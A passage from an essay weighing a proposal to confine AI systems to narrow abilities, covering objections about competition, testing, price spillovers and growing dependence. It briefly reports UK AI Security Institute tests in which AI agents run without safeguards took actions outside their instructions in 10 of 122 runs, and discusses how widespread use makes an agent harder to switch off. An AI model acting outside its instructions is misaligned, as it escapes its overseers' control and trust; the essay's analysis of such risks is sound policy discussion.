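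The proposal is about systems like AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold has been very useful to biologists, and it can't negotiate, write software or move money. The proposal excludes work that could do great damage and that people don't yet understand well enough to set reliable limits on it.

One objection is that developers have strong commercial reasons to build more general systems, so if only the cautious ones accept limits, others may build what they refused to. The proposal's answer is that bounded systems might deliver so much of the benefit that fewer people want the riskier, more general ones, and that governments could require limits in some areas. That answer depends on how much useful work needs broad abilities, which is still an open question.

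Another objection is that it may be hard to know what a system can't do. A language model that seems harmless by itself may become more capable when a company connects it to other software, so the test has to cover the whole system. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which Brunnermeier also discusses, show the difficulty. AI agents that had internet access and ran without the usual safeguards took actions outside their instructions in 10 of 122 runs.

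The most serious difficulty in confining an AI system to one market is that it can still affect other markets through prices. An agent that knew only about eggs could not lobby or break into computers, but if it served half of all retailers and saved them $1 a crate, it would still raise pig farmers' feed costs by 6 percent. Limits on capability can prevent some kinds of steering, but they don't prevent the effects of ordinary work done on a large scale.

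Supporters can reply that the proposal is meant to prevent unacceptable damage, and more expensive pig feed is not a catastrophe. That seems fair, but it makes confinement a matter of degree, and somebody has to choose how much effect on other markets to tolerate, as in Cerina's account of Marshall. They also have to check confinement again as the system spreads, because an assessment made when the agent served one retailer is a poor guide to its effects when it serves fifty.

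The system also becomes harder to interrupt as it spreads. Brunnermeier compares dependence on AI to dependence on satellite navigation, which has made paper maps hard to buy and weakened people's ability to find their way without it. If the 50 retailers have dismissed their human buyers, switching off the agent leaves half of the country's shops with nobody to order eggs.
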